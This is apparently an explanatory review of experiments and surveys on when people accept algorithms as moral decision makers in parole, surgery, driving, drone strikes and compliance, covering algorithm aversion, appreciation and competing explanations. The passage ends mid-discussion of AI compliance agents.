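# When people accept machines as moral decision makers and what that means for human oversight

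## What counts as accepting a machine as a moral decision maker?

Computer programs now help decide who gets an operation, who leaves prison and where a missile lands. Since the mid-2010s, psychologists, economists, lawyers and political scientists have run experiments and surveys to learn when people will let a machine make such decisions and when they insist on a human. The results depend a good deal on what the researchers asked, because a person can accept a machine in one sense and reject it in another.

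A parole board decides whether a prisoner may go free before the sentence ends. The board can read the file, hear the prisoner and vote without a program's help, or it can look at a program's risk score before voting. A program could also decide alone, by computing each prisoner's chance of a new offence and releasing everyone below some threshold. Louisiana has tried more than one arrangement. In 2021 LSU, the state university, described an old 13-question risk tool that was accurate 62% of the time and had helped the board choose whom to release. Under the current, stricter rule, only prisoners whom an algorithm rates low risk qualify for parole, according to ProPublica's *An Algorithm Deemed This Nearly Blind 70-Year-Old Prisoner a “Moderate Risk”* (2025). Calvin Alexander, the prisoner in the title, had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and kept a clean disciplinary record.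 ProPublica found that the program, called TIGER, scores prisoners on factors they cannot change and does not count efforts like these.

Researchers sort such arrangements by what they leave for a person to do. An advisory program supplies a score or a recommendation, and the board decides. A human is in the loop when a person must approve or make each decision. This includes every advisory arrangement, but also a program that drafts every ruling for an official to sign. With a human on the loop, the program acts while a person watches and can step in. For example, releases would go ahead by score unless a board member stopped one. Under full autonomy, the program's ruling stands, and nobody has the job of stopping it.

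Louisiana's rule fits none of these neatly. The program can deny a prisoner parole on its own, but only the board can grant it. The Louisiana Board of Pardons and Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes a new review of prisoners whose scores rule out parole but who will soon be released by law anyway. The board considers what supervision they might need but cannot make them eligible for parole. A survey that asked only whether "a computer should make parole decisions" would miss these distinctions.

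A person can be in the loop without having much control over the decision. An official who signs forty rulings an hour, with no idea how the system produces its scores, is still in the loop. Meaningful human control is a stricter standard that requires oversight by someone who understands the system, can intervene in time and can bear responsibility for the result. One concern behind this standard is automation bias, in which people follow a machine's output when their own evidence should have led them to reject it.

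### What makes a decision moral

These studies mostly use "moral decision" to mean one that can seriously harm or wrong someone. Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, chose what they considered the clearest cases, dilemmas in driving, law, medicine and war that bear directly on human life. The machine need not reason about right and wrong. Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2024), in *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, call a machine an implicit moral machine if its mistakes can harm people even though nobody programmed moral values into it, and an explicit one if it has to resolve dilemmas. A risk score like TIGER's is implicit because it only estimates a probability, and the harm comes from the legal consequences of that estimate.

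Accepting a machine as a moral decision maker also differs from thinking that it has a mind. Psychologists use the term "mind perception" for how far people credit something with agency (thinking and planning) and experience (feeling). Mind perception may help explain acceptance, but a person could believe a program has no feelings and still want it to screen parole files.

### Four kinds of acceptance and how to measure them

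The most direct way to measure acceptance is to ask people whether the machine should be allowed to make the decision. A permissibility rating is a survey score for how appropriate it is that a given agent makes a given decision. In Bigman and Gray's parole study, 240 Americans and Canadians read about either CompNet, a government supercomputer, or a state committee of experts and community representatives. They rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that it was appropriate for this agent to make parole decisions, that it should be the one to make them, and that someone should forbid it to make them (reverse-scored). This is a vignette experiment, in which people judge short written cases whose details the researchers vary at random. It used separate evaluation, in which each person judges only one option; in joint evaluation, each person would have seen both side by side. Such a rating has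 no consequences for the respondent, and it doesn't show what alternative the respondent has in mind, so someone who gives CompNet a 2 might still prefer it to a prejudiced board.

A forced choice measures acceptance of a machine against a specific alternative. *In Praise of Computation* (Sunstein and Reisch, 2025) reports that people split about evenly when asked to choose between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings. Many shifted toward the algorithm after learning something about it, and many others did not. A choice alone doesn't show how strongly people feel. An even split could come from a population that hardly cares or from two groups with firm views, and a respondent who finds both options unacceptable cannot say so.

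Conjoint experiments give more detail about people's reasons. Participants judge or choose between options that vary in several features at once, and their answers show how much weight each feature carries. For parole, a researcher might present pairs of imaginary systems that differ in error rate, cost, whether prisoners receive an explanation, and whether a human has the final say. However, the weights depend on the ranges the researcher picks. A human's final say may seem trivial when error rates range from 5% to 50%, but important when they range from 5% to 6%.

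Following a machine's advice is something else again. The usual measure is weight on advice. A participant makes an estimate, sees the advice, and estimates again:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 150 pounds, hears 170 and settles on 160 has given the advice a weight of 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. The weight measures behaviour, but a board member could rely heavily on a risk score and still oppose letting it determine the final decision. A high weight can also reflect good sense or automation bias, and distinguishing them requires knowing the true answer.

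There is direct evidence that people do not necessarily give more weight to advice from the kind of adviser they prefer. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, asked people to forecast geopolitical events. Participants said they preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, and in a second study they preferred a mixture of the two. None of these preferences affected how much they revised their forecasts after seeing the advice. The revisions depended mainly on how far the advice was from their first forecast and how confident the adviser was relative to them.

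Finally, people judge a machine's decision after the fact. Researchers ask them how much blame the machine or its operators deserve, or how fair the decision process was, apart from its outcome (procedural fairness). Questions of blame raise the worry about a responsibility gap, in which no person seems fairly answerable for a harm because a machine made the decision. These judgments do not neatly match judgments of permissibility. In the experiments that Bonnefon and colleagues review, people blame a self-driving car more than a human driver for a comparable crash, but when car and driver fail together, they typically blame the driver most. People are also less outraged when a machine discriminates than when a human does. This may only be because they suspect no malice, so it does not show that they want machines in charge.

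Putting money at stake is one way to give participants' answers consequences, because a participant who picks the worse forecaster earns less. Researchers can hardly make a real prisoner's freedom depend on a participant's choice, which is one reason the best-known incentive studies concern harmless forecasts with a checkable answer.

### Reading an effect size

Because the scales differ, many papers report Cohen's d, which is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around the average. In Bigman and Gray's parole study, the average permissibility rating was 3.42 for the human committee and 1.80 for CompNet, a gap of 1.62. The standard deviations were 0.95 and 1.06, which combine to about 1.006, so d = 1.62 / 1.006 = 1.61.

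By a common convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If answers followed bell curves, a d of 1.61 would mean that a randomly chosen reader of the committee version gave a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the CompNet version about 87% of the time. At d = 0.4 the figure is about 61%, not far from the 50% expected if there were no difference. But d measures only the gap between the two groups. Averages of 4.9 and 3.3 with the same spread would give nearly the same d, even though most people would then accept the machine.

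### Two findings from harmless tasks

Algorithm aversion means preferring a human to a machine even where the machine does as well or better, but not all authors use the term that way. *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion*, a 2021 working paper, distinguishes researchers who use it only when the algorithm is recognisably the better option from those who use it for any basic disapproval of an algorithm that may be superior. Bigman and Gray use "averse" even more loosely in their title, to mean finding a machine's moral decisions less acceptable than a human's.

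*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) popularized the term in its title. It reported five studies, with 361, 206, 410, 1,036 and 354 participants. In the first, people played a business school admissions officer and predicted how well past students had done, using data such as test scores and essay quality. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. Before the main task, one group saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, another made 15 forecasts of their own and saw the true results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own ten forecasts or the model's, at $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the true result. In other studies, people predicted how US states ranked by number of airline passengers, or chose between the model's forecasts and another person's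 instead of their own.

The model was more accurate throughout. Human forecasters made 15–29% more error on the student task and 90–97% more on the airline task. Yet in all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it. Most people who saw both forecasters (610 of 741, or 83%) saw the model outperform the human, and they still chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform. In the 410-person study, the drop in this group was too small to rule out chance, but the 1,036-person repeat found the drop again.

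Seeing the model's errors also lowered people's confidence in it, while seeing their own, larger errors did little to their self-confidence. In the first study, average confidence in the model on a five-point scale was 3.04 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Unrealistic expectations may partly explain this, since people with no experience of the airline task expected the model to place about 30 of 50 states exactly, and it placed 6. Participants also thought that humans learn from mistakes better than models do, so a model's error may have looked permanent. In the largest study, among participants who expected the model to make more perfect predictions than they would, 55% still bet on it after seeing it perform, compared with 63% of those who had not seen it perform.

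Four years later, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported what looked like the reverse in *Algorithm appreciation*. Algorithm appreciation means giving more weight to advice or decisions from a machine than to the same ones from a human. In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" (he weighed 164) and guessed again. Only the label on the advice varied. People who thought it came from an algorithm gave the advice an average weight of 0.45, against 0.30 for those who thought it came from other people (d = 0.42). The pattern held for forecasts of song rankings (0.37 against 0.21) and even of romantic attraction (0.38 against 0.26). The 119 researchers asked to predict the attraction result expected aversion on average.

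People still preferred the algorithm when they evaluated both advisers together. Of 52 people who could choose their adviser, 75% chose the algorithm. By contrast, 70 national security professionals discounted advice from any source, which made their forecasts less accurate. Appreciating an algorithm's advice also falls well short of deferring to it. In a further experiment, the algorithm drew on 314 people's estimates, so the best policy was to adopt its figure outright, but participants gave it a weight of only 0.34.

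The two papers mostly describe reactions at different points. Logg and colleagues measured reactions before anyone had seen the algorithm make a mistake, and they note that participants in the 2015 studies who had seen no results either favoured the model or were about evenly divided. They also reran the airline task with 403 people and no performance data. When asked whose estimate should determine their bonus, 88% chose the algorithm's over another participant's and 66% chose it over their own. So some of the apparent distrust of machines is confidence in oneself. Dietvorst and colleagues had also found some evidence of this, since their participants bet on the model more readily against a stranger than against themselves. The tasks differed too, because people taking advice can adjust their estimate partway, whereas the 2015 design made them rely on the model entirely or not at all.

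Both papers predate the spread of chatbots, and later work has complicated the reconciliation. In *Does algorithm aversion occur in advice taking?* (2025), Schultze and Darrah noted that advice-taking studies seldom find aversion. They designed an experiment to make aversion as likely as possible, and found appreciation instead. Seeing errors may therefore matter more when people must hand over the whole decision than when they can adjust their own. A meta-analysis of 163 studies, summarised in MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), found both aversion and appreciation, depending on the task.

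In parole, unlike in all these tasks, people see only some of the machine's mistakes. Someone who forecasts airline traffic learns the true rank every time. When a parole program releases someone who reoffends, the mistake may reach the newspapers, but a prisoner whom it wrongly keeps inside has no chance to prove it wrong. People who lose faith in the program after visible errors would be reacting to only one of the two kinds of mistake it can make.

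## Do people object to machines making life-and-death decisions?

In most studies people object, but how strongly depends on the case and on how researchers ask the question. The standard reference is still Bigman and Gray's series of nine studies from 2018, which predates the spread of chatbots. It covers parole, driving, surgery and drone strikes. The participants were Americans and Canadians on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and typically earned 20 or 30 cents.

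The driving study was the simplest. Its 242 participants read that driving sometimes involves life-and-death decisions for people inside and outside the car. Some then read that a human driver would make these decisions in a new car model, while the others read that "an autonomous computer program will be the one making these decisions". On the 5-point permissibility scale, the driver averaged 4.33 and the program 2.80. Participants weren't told how well the driver or the program drove. The program's rating was only just below the midpoint, so much of the gap comes from people's strong approval of the human driver, the arrangement they already live with.

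The parole program, CompNet, scored much lower than the human committee (1.80 against 3.42), but the two were less evenly matched. The committee included legal and mental health experts, while CompNet had no stated knowledge of prisoners. All participants also read that parole decisions involve the prisoner's remorse and emotional testimony from victims. They could have doubted CompNet's ability to decide parole without objecting to machines in general.

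In both studies, readers might also have assumed that the machine would make worse decisions. Bigman and Gray therefore wrote stories in which a human and a machine make the same decision with the same result. In one, a car has hit a boy, who is stable but will probably be paralysed for life. A new operation could repair his spinal cord but has a 5% chance of killing him. There is little time, and nobody can reach his parents. Either Dr. Jones or HealthComp, an "autonomous statistics-based computer system", decides to operate, and the boy dies. In another, a US drone over a crowded suburb of Baghdad spots a man who looks like a known terrorist. Either Colonel Jones or CompNet decides to fire. The missile misses the man and kills four children on their way to school.

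Since a bad ending might turn people against a machine in particular, later versions ended well. In one, the missile killed the terrorist and only slightly injured a few bystanders. In another, Jason recovered fully. The averages from Bigman and Gray's studies were as follows, with Cohen's d worked out from the means and standard deviations:

| Decision | Outcome | Human | Machine | Gap | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
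| Driving | Not stated | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.53 | 1.6 |
| Parole | Not stated | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.62 | 1.6 |
| Surgery | Child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.90 | 0.8 |
| Surgery | Child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.72 | 0.6 |
| Drone strike | Four children die | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.28 | 1.2 |
| Drone strike | Good and bad endings combined | 3.53 | 1.90 | 1.63 | 1.5 |

The machine scored lower every time, but the gap in surgery was only about half the gap in parole. Dr. Jones and Colonel Jones both scored below the midpoint when people died, so readers were not keen on the human deciding either. In the surgery story, some may have wanted the parents to choose instead.

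The last row comes from a study of 485 people that varied the ending as well as the decision maker. A good ending raised ratings of both the colonel and the computer, by 0.71 points on average, and any difference between the two increases was too small to rule out chance. People evidently care how a decision turns out, but a good result did not remove their objection to the machine.

### A machine without a mind

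Bigman and Gray argue that people object because they see machines as lacking a full mind. In the parole study, CompNet scored 2.73 out of 5 for agency (thinking and planning), while the committee scored 3.88. For experience (feeling), CompNet scored 1.20 and the committee 3.70.

A mediation analysis estimates how much of the gap in permissibility is explained by ratings of mind. It multiplies the difference between the machine's and the human's ratings by how much permissibility rises with each point of those ratings among people who read about the same decision maker. In the parole study, ratings of agency explained about 0.8 points of the gap and ratings of experience 0.2, leaving 0.6 unexplained. In the fatal surgery study, no reliable gap remained once the analysis included both ratings.

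Whether thinking (agency) or feeling (experience) mattered more seems to depend on how the studies described the machine. In the fatal surgery story and the main drone studies, participants read that the machine was "totally lacking in emotional compassion", while the human had a great capacity for it. This is close to telling people what to object to, so Bigman and Gray reran the fatal drone story without those descriptions. The gap barely shrank, from 1.28 points to 1.12, so the objection does not depend on the phrase. But the part explained by experience fell from about 0.9 points to 0.5, while the part explained by agency doubled from 0.2 to 0.4. In the parole and successful surgery studies, which also didn't mention compassion when describing the machine, agency explained more of the gap than experience did. The wording may therefore have made the machine's lack of feeling look like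 a bigger reason for the objection than it usually is.

The mediation analysis also doesn't establish which way the effect runs. People may object to a machine deciding because they think it lacks a mind, or they may rate its mind lower because they dislike the idea of it deciding. In addition, almost everyone agreed that the machines had no feelings, with average experience scores in these studies between 1.08 and 1.26, where 1 is the lowest possible. Because these scores varied so little among people who read about a machine, the estimated link between perceived feeling and permissibility must come mostly from people who read about a human.

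Bigman and Gray tested that link directly for humans. They described Colonel Jones to 485 people as having more or less capacity for thought and for feeling. Permissibility was 3.27 for the more thoughtful colonel and 2.71 for the less thoughtful one, and 3.24 against 2.76 for more and less feeling. This is good evidence that a decision maker's apparent mind matters. But even the colonels with less of one capacity scored well above CompNet's 1.90 in the similar drone study, so a perceived lack of mind is probably one of several reasons people object to machines making these decisions.

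### Advice, a warmer voice and a better record

Bigman and Gray then tried three ways of making the machine more acceptable, all using Jason's operation. First, they asked 100 people who should decide. Only 4 chose HealthComp alone, 32 chose Dr. Jones alone, and 64 chose Dr. Jones after hearing HealthComp's recommendation. Most people saw some value in the machine, as long as a doctor made the decision. But nearly a third did not want the doctor even to hear its recommendation, although the doctor could have ignored it.

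In the second attempt, 240 people heard HealthComp speak. Some heard an expressive voice say it could feel emotions, and the others heard a flat computer voice say it had none. The expressive voice raised ratings of experience from 1.14 to 1.95, still a low score. Permissibility was 2.43 with the expressive voice and 2.29 with the flat one, a difference that chance could easily produce. Bigman and Gray suspect that a machine claiming feelings also unsettles people, which would cancel the benefit. A simpler possibility is that hardly anyone believed the machine's claim to have feelings.

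The third attempt concerned expertise, and the result depended heavily on how the question was asked. In one version, 201 people chose between Dr. Jones and HealthComp. When both had a success rate of 75%, 7% chose HealthComp. When HealthComp's rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%, 72% chose HealthComp. If people had a rule against machines making such decisions, a better success rate should not have led so many to choose HealthComp.

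In the other version, each person read about only one decision maker, with a success rate of either 75% or 95%, and rated its permissibility. Everyone learned that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average. The higher success rate made no detectable difference. Dr. Jones with an average record scored 2.94 and HealthComp with an excellent one scored 2.63, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

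Bigman and Gray attribute this to the difference between joint and separate evaluation. A gap of twenty percentage points is easier to overlook when people judge one option alone than when they compare the options side by side. That is plausible, but participants in the two versions also answered different questions. Choosing who should operate on Jason invites people to think about his chances, whereas rating whether it is "appropriate" for HealthComp to decide may make them think about authority or responsibility. People who chose HealthComp might still have given it a low permissibility rating. They also could not choose the doctor with the machine's advice, which had been the most popular option when it was available.

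The separate ratings also don't show that people are stubborn about machines, because the higher success rate did not detectably help Dr. Jones either. If a doctor who succeeds 95% of the time looks no more suitable than one who succeeds 75% of the time, the scale measures little about competence. The ratings are therefore weak evidence about whether people would accept a more reliable machine.

HealthComp's track record may even have reduced people's objections a little. In this version, both decision makers had made such decisions at the hospital for three years, and HealthComp had been at least as successful as the average doctor. The gap between human and machine was 0.45 points, the smallest in the series, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 in the earlier surgery studies, where readers learned nothing about past performance. The studies used different participants and somewhat different stories,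 so the comparison is only suggestive.

### How good is this evidence?

The basic gap is large and appeared with every story, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. It is less clear what the gap means, because participants were judging strangers' fates and a machine that did not exist. Bigman and Gray say the objection might be weaker or stronger if the patient were your own child. They also note that they never tested decisions without moral weight, so people may dislike handing machines many kinds of decisions, not only life-and-death ones.

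Some evidence also comes from decisions that, unlike permissibility ratings, have real consequences. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022) reviews laboratory work in which a decision counts as moral if it harms or benefits someone who has no part in it. In one such experiment, where the stakes were money rather than lives, Gogoll and Uhl (2018) found a strong aversion to delegating tasks to an algorithm when the result affected other people.

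Another, less discussed limitation is that in every story with a stated decision, the machine chose the risky action, either operating or firing. No participant read about HealthComp deciding not to operate on Jason, or CompNet holding its fire because the suburb was crowded. So we can't tell from the series whether people object to machines making these decisions or to machines taking actions that might kill.

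One further study, reported in the online supplement, measured how often people chose a machine over a human for a medical decision when the machine would save money. Bigman and Gray call its results somewhat ambiguous and say they included it to guard against the "file drawer problem", the tendency of researchers to leave awkward results unpublished. In their one-sentence summary, they write that people often chose the machine "despite the cost-saving benefits" of choosing it, but "despite" would make sense only if people had chosen the human. If the first half of that sentence is right, many people preferred the machine in this case.

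Some of the printed statistics are wrong as well. The most misleading one concerns the separate ratings in the expertise study, where the effect of having a machine instead of a doctor appears as F(1,405) = 14.36 with a partial eta squared of 0.34. F compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. Partial eta squared is the share of variation that goes with one factor after setting the others aside, and here it follows directly from F:

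partial η² = 14.36 ÷ (14.36 + 405) = 0.034

The 34% figure probably results from a missing zero. It would make this one of the largest effects in the series, but at 3% it is the weakest of the human–machine gaps. There are smaller errors too. The standard deviation for the expressive voice, 2.43, repeats the mean and is impossible on a scale from 1 to 5. The statistical test in the driving study implies 240 participants, although only 219 should have remained after Bigman and Gray excluded those who failed a comprehension question. None of these errors changes the direction of a result.

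### Does familiarity change people's minds?

*When Do People Want AI to Make Decisions?* (Kramer, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2018) gives reasons to think that people become more willing to let machines make decisions as they get used to them. We would not expect much of this effect if people rejected machines because machines cannot feel. The paper reports three surveys of about 100 people each, also on Mechanical Turk. Participants read 18 scenarios, ranging from choosing advertisements and setting a car's following distance to sentencing criminals, and rated on a 7-point scale whether computers or humans should decide.

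The answers varied a good deal between scenarios. People tended to prefer computers for jobs like advertising and following distance, where they might already have heard of computers being used, so the second and third surveys asked about familiarity directly. In the second, people who knew more about computers doing a particular job were more willing to have computers do it in 16 of the 18 scenarios, but in the third this held in only 7. The only other thing that mattered consistently was how good people thought computers and humans were at complicated tasks. Age, empathy, risk-taking, impulsiveness and political outlook showed no consistent relationship with people's preferences.

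These are correlations, and they could arise because computers first take over the jobs that suit them. Kramer and colleagues therefore tried to create familiarity, using kidney exchanges, in which patients who have a willing but unsuitable donor swap donors with one another. Few participants had heard of computers or humans running such exchanges, and average opinion was close to the middle of the scale. In two experiments with 177 people in total, participants gave their preferences before and after reading an article about kidney exchange. On average, their preferences moved 0.49 points towards computers on a 5-point scale.

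Some versions of the article said that computers already ran some exchanges, that computers were believed to achieve higher success rates, or both. The version with both statements worked best, but oddly, the version with neither came second, ahead of those with only one. A follow-up with 154 people suggested a reason. When participants imagined hearing from a trusted authority that computers already coordinated exchanges, they moved 0.78 points towards computers. They moved 0.29 points towards humans instead when the authority added that there was not yet enough data to tell whether computers did it better. People seem to treat the use of a machine as a sign that it works, unless they are told that the evidence is still lacking.

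The half-point shift deserves some caution because everyone read one of the articles, so no group simply answered twice, and some participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. The article also included a diagram of donors and patients to be matched, which makes kidney exchange look like the kind of puzzle computers are good at. And people who start out undecided are easier to sway than people who give CompNet a 1.7 for firing missiles.

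Kramer and colleagues told some participants that humans could override the computers. This made no significant difference in any of the three surveys, even after they added reminders before each question. The result looks inconsistent with the popularity of the advised doctor, but the advised doctor is in the loop and makes the decision, whereas an override only puts a human on the loop. People may care much more about who decides than about who holds a veto, though participants working through 18 scenarios may also have paid little attention to the override.

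### Has the objection weakened?

If people accept machines more as they become familiar with them, attitudes should have softened since 2018. The closest recent test, from China, is *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (Dong, You and Li, 2025), which used a three-item, 5-point permissibility scale like Bigman and Gray's. In one experiment, 269 participants read about a car knocked out of control by another vehicle on a cliff road. The car can either run over two pedestrians or swerve off the cliff and kill its driver. Either an experienced human driver or an equally skilled autonomous system makes the choice.

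Before participants knew what would happen, they rated the human driver 4.00 on average and the AI 2.27. That gap of 1.73 points is slightly larger than the one in the North American driving study seven years earlier. It is also hard to attribute to unfamiliarity, since 59% of these participants reported experience with fully self-driving vehicles, though this was not verified. The participants were young, with an average age of 25.

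Once people saw the outcome, the gap halved, to 3.50 for the human driver and 2.65 for the AI. Most of the change came from cases in which the car stayed on the road and killed the pedestrians. In those cases, the human's rating fell from 4.03 to 2.92 and the AI's rose from 2.24 to 2.77, which left the two almost level. A human driver must either swerve off the cliff and die or stay on the road and kill two people. The AI has no life at stake, so it can't be heroic or selfish in the same way. In a second dilemma, with 254 other participants, there were pedestrians on both sides and the driver's life wasn't at stake, and people still rated the human higher.

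Evidence from Europe suggests that the objection depends on what the machine decides. *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari et al., 2025) reports eight experiments with 5,837 people in English, Czech and Finnish. Most of the experiments described a man who has been in a coma for five years and will probably never wake. A human or a robot doctor in the year 2051 decides whether to switch off his life support, and participants rated their moral approval of the decision on a 7-point scale. When the doctor switched it off, English-speaking participants approved 0.76 points more if the doctor was human, and Czech participants 0.52 points more. When the doctor kept it on, neither group's approval differed significantly between the human and the robot.

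If people objected to machines making life-and-death decisions in general, the objection should have shown up both times. Here, people disliked a machine deciding to let someone die. That fits the gap in Bigman and Gray's stories, where the machine always took the dangerous option. The match is imperfect, because approving of a decision differs from accepting the decision-maker.

Laakasuo and colleagues also found that when an AI recommended switching off life support and a human doctor made the final decision, people approved less than when the adviser was human too. This is consistent with 64 people choosing an advised doctor for Jason, because they were comparing options side by side before an operation that might cure him, whereas these participants judged a single arrangement after it had ended in a decision to let a patient die.

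The results are inconsistent. When the patient was conscious and asked to die, people approved of the human doctor significantly more in three of four procedures, the exception being removal of a respirator. The reported results for medically assisted death do not support the abstract's simpler claim that the gap disappears for active euthanasia. When Laakasuo and colleagues described both doctors as highly competent, approval was about equal for switching off life support but differed for keeping it on. They call the whole series exploratory because none of their hypotheses held up consistently.

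People may still welcome AI as an enforcer of moral rules. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes making a moral decision from enforcing a rule that people have already agreed on, such as a ban on forced labour in a company's supply chain. Across five studies, people judged AI enforcers more favourably than human ones. An enforcer doesn't have to settle what is right, so people could prefer AI in this role and still object to machines like HealthComp.

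These studies show no sign that the objection has weakened, but none of them measured a trend. Measuring one would require the 2018 wording and a comparable North American sample, and the later studies changed the country, the story or the scale, often all three. The machines in them are also not much like today's chatbots. Dong and colleagues asked about a driving system, and Laakasuo and colleagues about a hospital robot decades in the future. People might think a chatbot that talks fluently about Jason's injuries has more of a mind than HealthComp did. On Bigman and Gray's account, this should make the chatbot more acceptable as a decision maker, although the expressive voice in their own study made almost no difference.

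## Why do people reject machines in some moral roles and prefer them in others?

People often prefer a program to a human for enforcing a company's ban on forced labour. That program lacks a mind just as CompNet and HealthComp do, so the lack of a mind can't be the only reason people object to those two. Other explanations focus on how people think machines decide, what kind of task it is, and what a human might do in the machine's place.

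The evidence for the mind explanation has gaps. Ratings of a machine's mind only correlate with how permissible people find it for the machine to make decisions, and HealthComp was no more acceptable when it spoke in an expressive voice and said it had feelings. *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs* (Dietvorst and Bartels, 2022) also notes that earlier studies had not shown that people's preference for humans gets stronger as decisions become more morally relevant.

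### The belief that machines weigh only consequences

Dietvorst and Bartels propose that people expect algorithms to maximise, which means choosing an outcome in advance and then doing whatever is likely to produce the most of it. Google Maps does something similar when it looks for the fastest route, and hardly anyone minds. But many people think some acts are wrong even if they lead to better results, and they distrust human advisers who reason otherwise. They also think the right goal can change from case to case, whereas a maximiser keeps the goal it started with.

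In the first experiment, 707 people read about one of seven decisions by a health insurer, such as which customers to send advertisements to or whether to cover a prescribed medicine. They rated how likely an employee and an algorithm were to maximise. The algorithm scored 0.83 points higher on a 5-point scale, and the gap was about the same for all seven decisions.

Another 706 people imagined being customers of an insurer that was about to replace an employee with an algorithm for one of seven decisions. Those who read about decisions on advertisements had little moral conviction about the matter (2.26 out of 5) and little intention of switching insurers (1.81 out of 5). For prescriptions, moral conviction averaged 3.63 and intention to switch 3.38. Across the seven decisions, the two measures were strongly correlated (0.93, where 1 is perfect). However, nobody read about the employee being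 replaced by another person, so some customers might have disliked any change to how the insurer handles their prescriptions.

Two more experiments, with 201 and 405 people, did offer a human alternative. Participants considered six choices between groups of people, from who receives a shop's flyer to whom a helicopter rescues from a flood. They read that the human and the algorithm were equally accurate, but the more moral conviction they felt about a choice, the more they preferred the human. In the larger experiment, this held after Dietvorst and Bartels accounted for how important people thought the choice was, so high stakes alone don't seem to explain the objection.

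The last and best test of this explanation was whether people also object to a human who maximises. About 1,500 people read that either a new employee or an algorithm would decide which prescriptions their insurer covered, and some also read that the employee or algorithm would be trained to maximise. The intention to switch insurers averaged 2.10 for the ordinary employee and 2.66 for the employee trained to maximise. For the algorithm, training raised it only from 2.91 to 3.08, presumably because people already expected an algorithm to maximise. Training therefore narrowed the gap between human and algorithm from 0.81 points to 0.42. In this case, the expectation of maximising may account for about half of the additional objection to the algorithm.

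That estimate depends on how readers understood the training. They learned that the decision maker worked for a health insurer and would go only by "measurable costs and benefits derived from data". They could easily have suspected that the costs were the insurer's own, in which case they were objecting to stinginess. None of the experiments described an algorithm that maximised something plainly good, such as patients' health.

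The explanation does fit one result from the euthanasia experiments. People approved less of a robot doctor than of a human one when the doctor switched off life support, but not when the doctor kept it on. Switching it off looks more like seeking a better outcome by breaking a rule against killing.

### Tasks that seem subjective

People might instead object because moral questions seem to be matters of opinion. In *Let the Machine Decide*, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) report six experiments with more than 56,000 participants and argue that people trust algorithms with measurable facts but not with questions that call for intuition. In one experiment, people saw advertisements for dating or financial advice from either a human or an algorithm. For dating advice, 2.1% clicked on the human's advertisement and 0.5% on the algorithm's. For financial advice, the rates were 1.8% and 1.6%.

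Dating and finance differ in many ways, so it is more informative to keep the task the same and change how people see it. Castelo and colleagues did this with a second pair of advertisements, described in Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020). Both offered dating advice from an algorithm, but one added that studies show "objective, quantifiable data is the best way to choose who to date", and more people clicked on it. But the added sentence also says that the method works, so people may have clicked because the advice sounded better rather than because dating sounded more objective.

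In another experiment, researchers asked people to use an algorithm's prediction of a stock index. Reliance on the algorithm was 0.41 when the researchers described stock prices as depending on numerical indicators, and 0.22 when they described prices as depending on feelings and intuition. The difference almost disappeared (0.40 against 0.36) among people who had read that algorithms can make art and music and understand emotions. HealthComp's expressive voice had no such benefit, perhaps because it claimed to have feelings, while these algorithms were only said to understand other people's, which is easier to believe and more obviously useful.

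These experiments predate the spread of chatbots, and the effect may since have faded in some settings. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) found that people evaluating answers to objective and subjective economic questions did not systematically favour those that came from humans. But judging an answer or clicking on an advertisement for dating advice requires much less trust than handing over a decision, so this research gives only indirect evidence about parole or surgery.

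### Machines with nothing to gain

The experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues concern work in which humans can profit from cheating. For example, a company that has promised not to use forced labour needs someone to check its suppliers, and a human checker may have a bonus to protect, while an AI does not. In the third experiment, 299 people read about a bank whose compliance agent was either a human or an AI. The AI scored 5.24 on a 7-point scale and the human 4.21. Half of the questions asked whether people would bank there, and the other half, adapted from Bigman and Gray, asked about appropriateness. People had judged CompNet unfavourably on similar questions.

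Participants also suspected the AI of ulterior motives less than they suspected the human (3.02 against 4.36), and a mediation analysis linked this to their higher ratings of the AI. As with mind perception, such an analysis doesn't show whether lower suspicion raised the ratings or the reverse. Nyilasy and colleagues therefore tried to change the suspicion directly. They told some of 601 participants that the company's agent, whether human or AI, had previously put profit ahead of ethical guidelines. If the AI's advantage came from its apparent lack of motives, this information should have removed that advantage.

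The AI's small lead stayed at about 0.3 points, as intentions to buy the company's shoes fell by about 1.35 points for both agents. But the news did not make people equally suspicious of the two. They still suspected the human more (5.34 against 4.84), so the experiment neither confirms nor refutes the explanation. It does show that people readily believe an AI serves its owner's interests if they hear that it has done so.

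The comparison in these first four experiments also favored the AI. The stories stressed the temptation to cheat, and several mentioned that executives earned more when profits rose. Nyilasy and colleagues included this conflict of interest on purpose, because compliance rules exist to guard against it. The AI did better than people with a reason to cheat, but we don't know how it would compare with an independent inspector.

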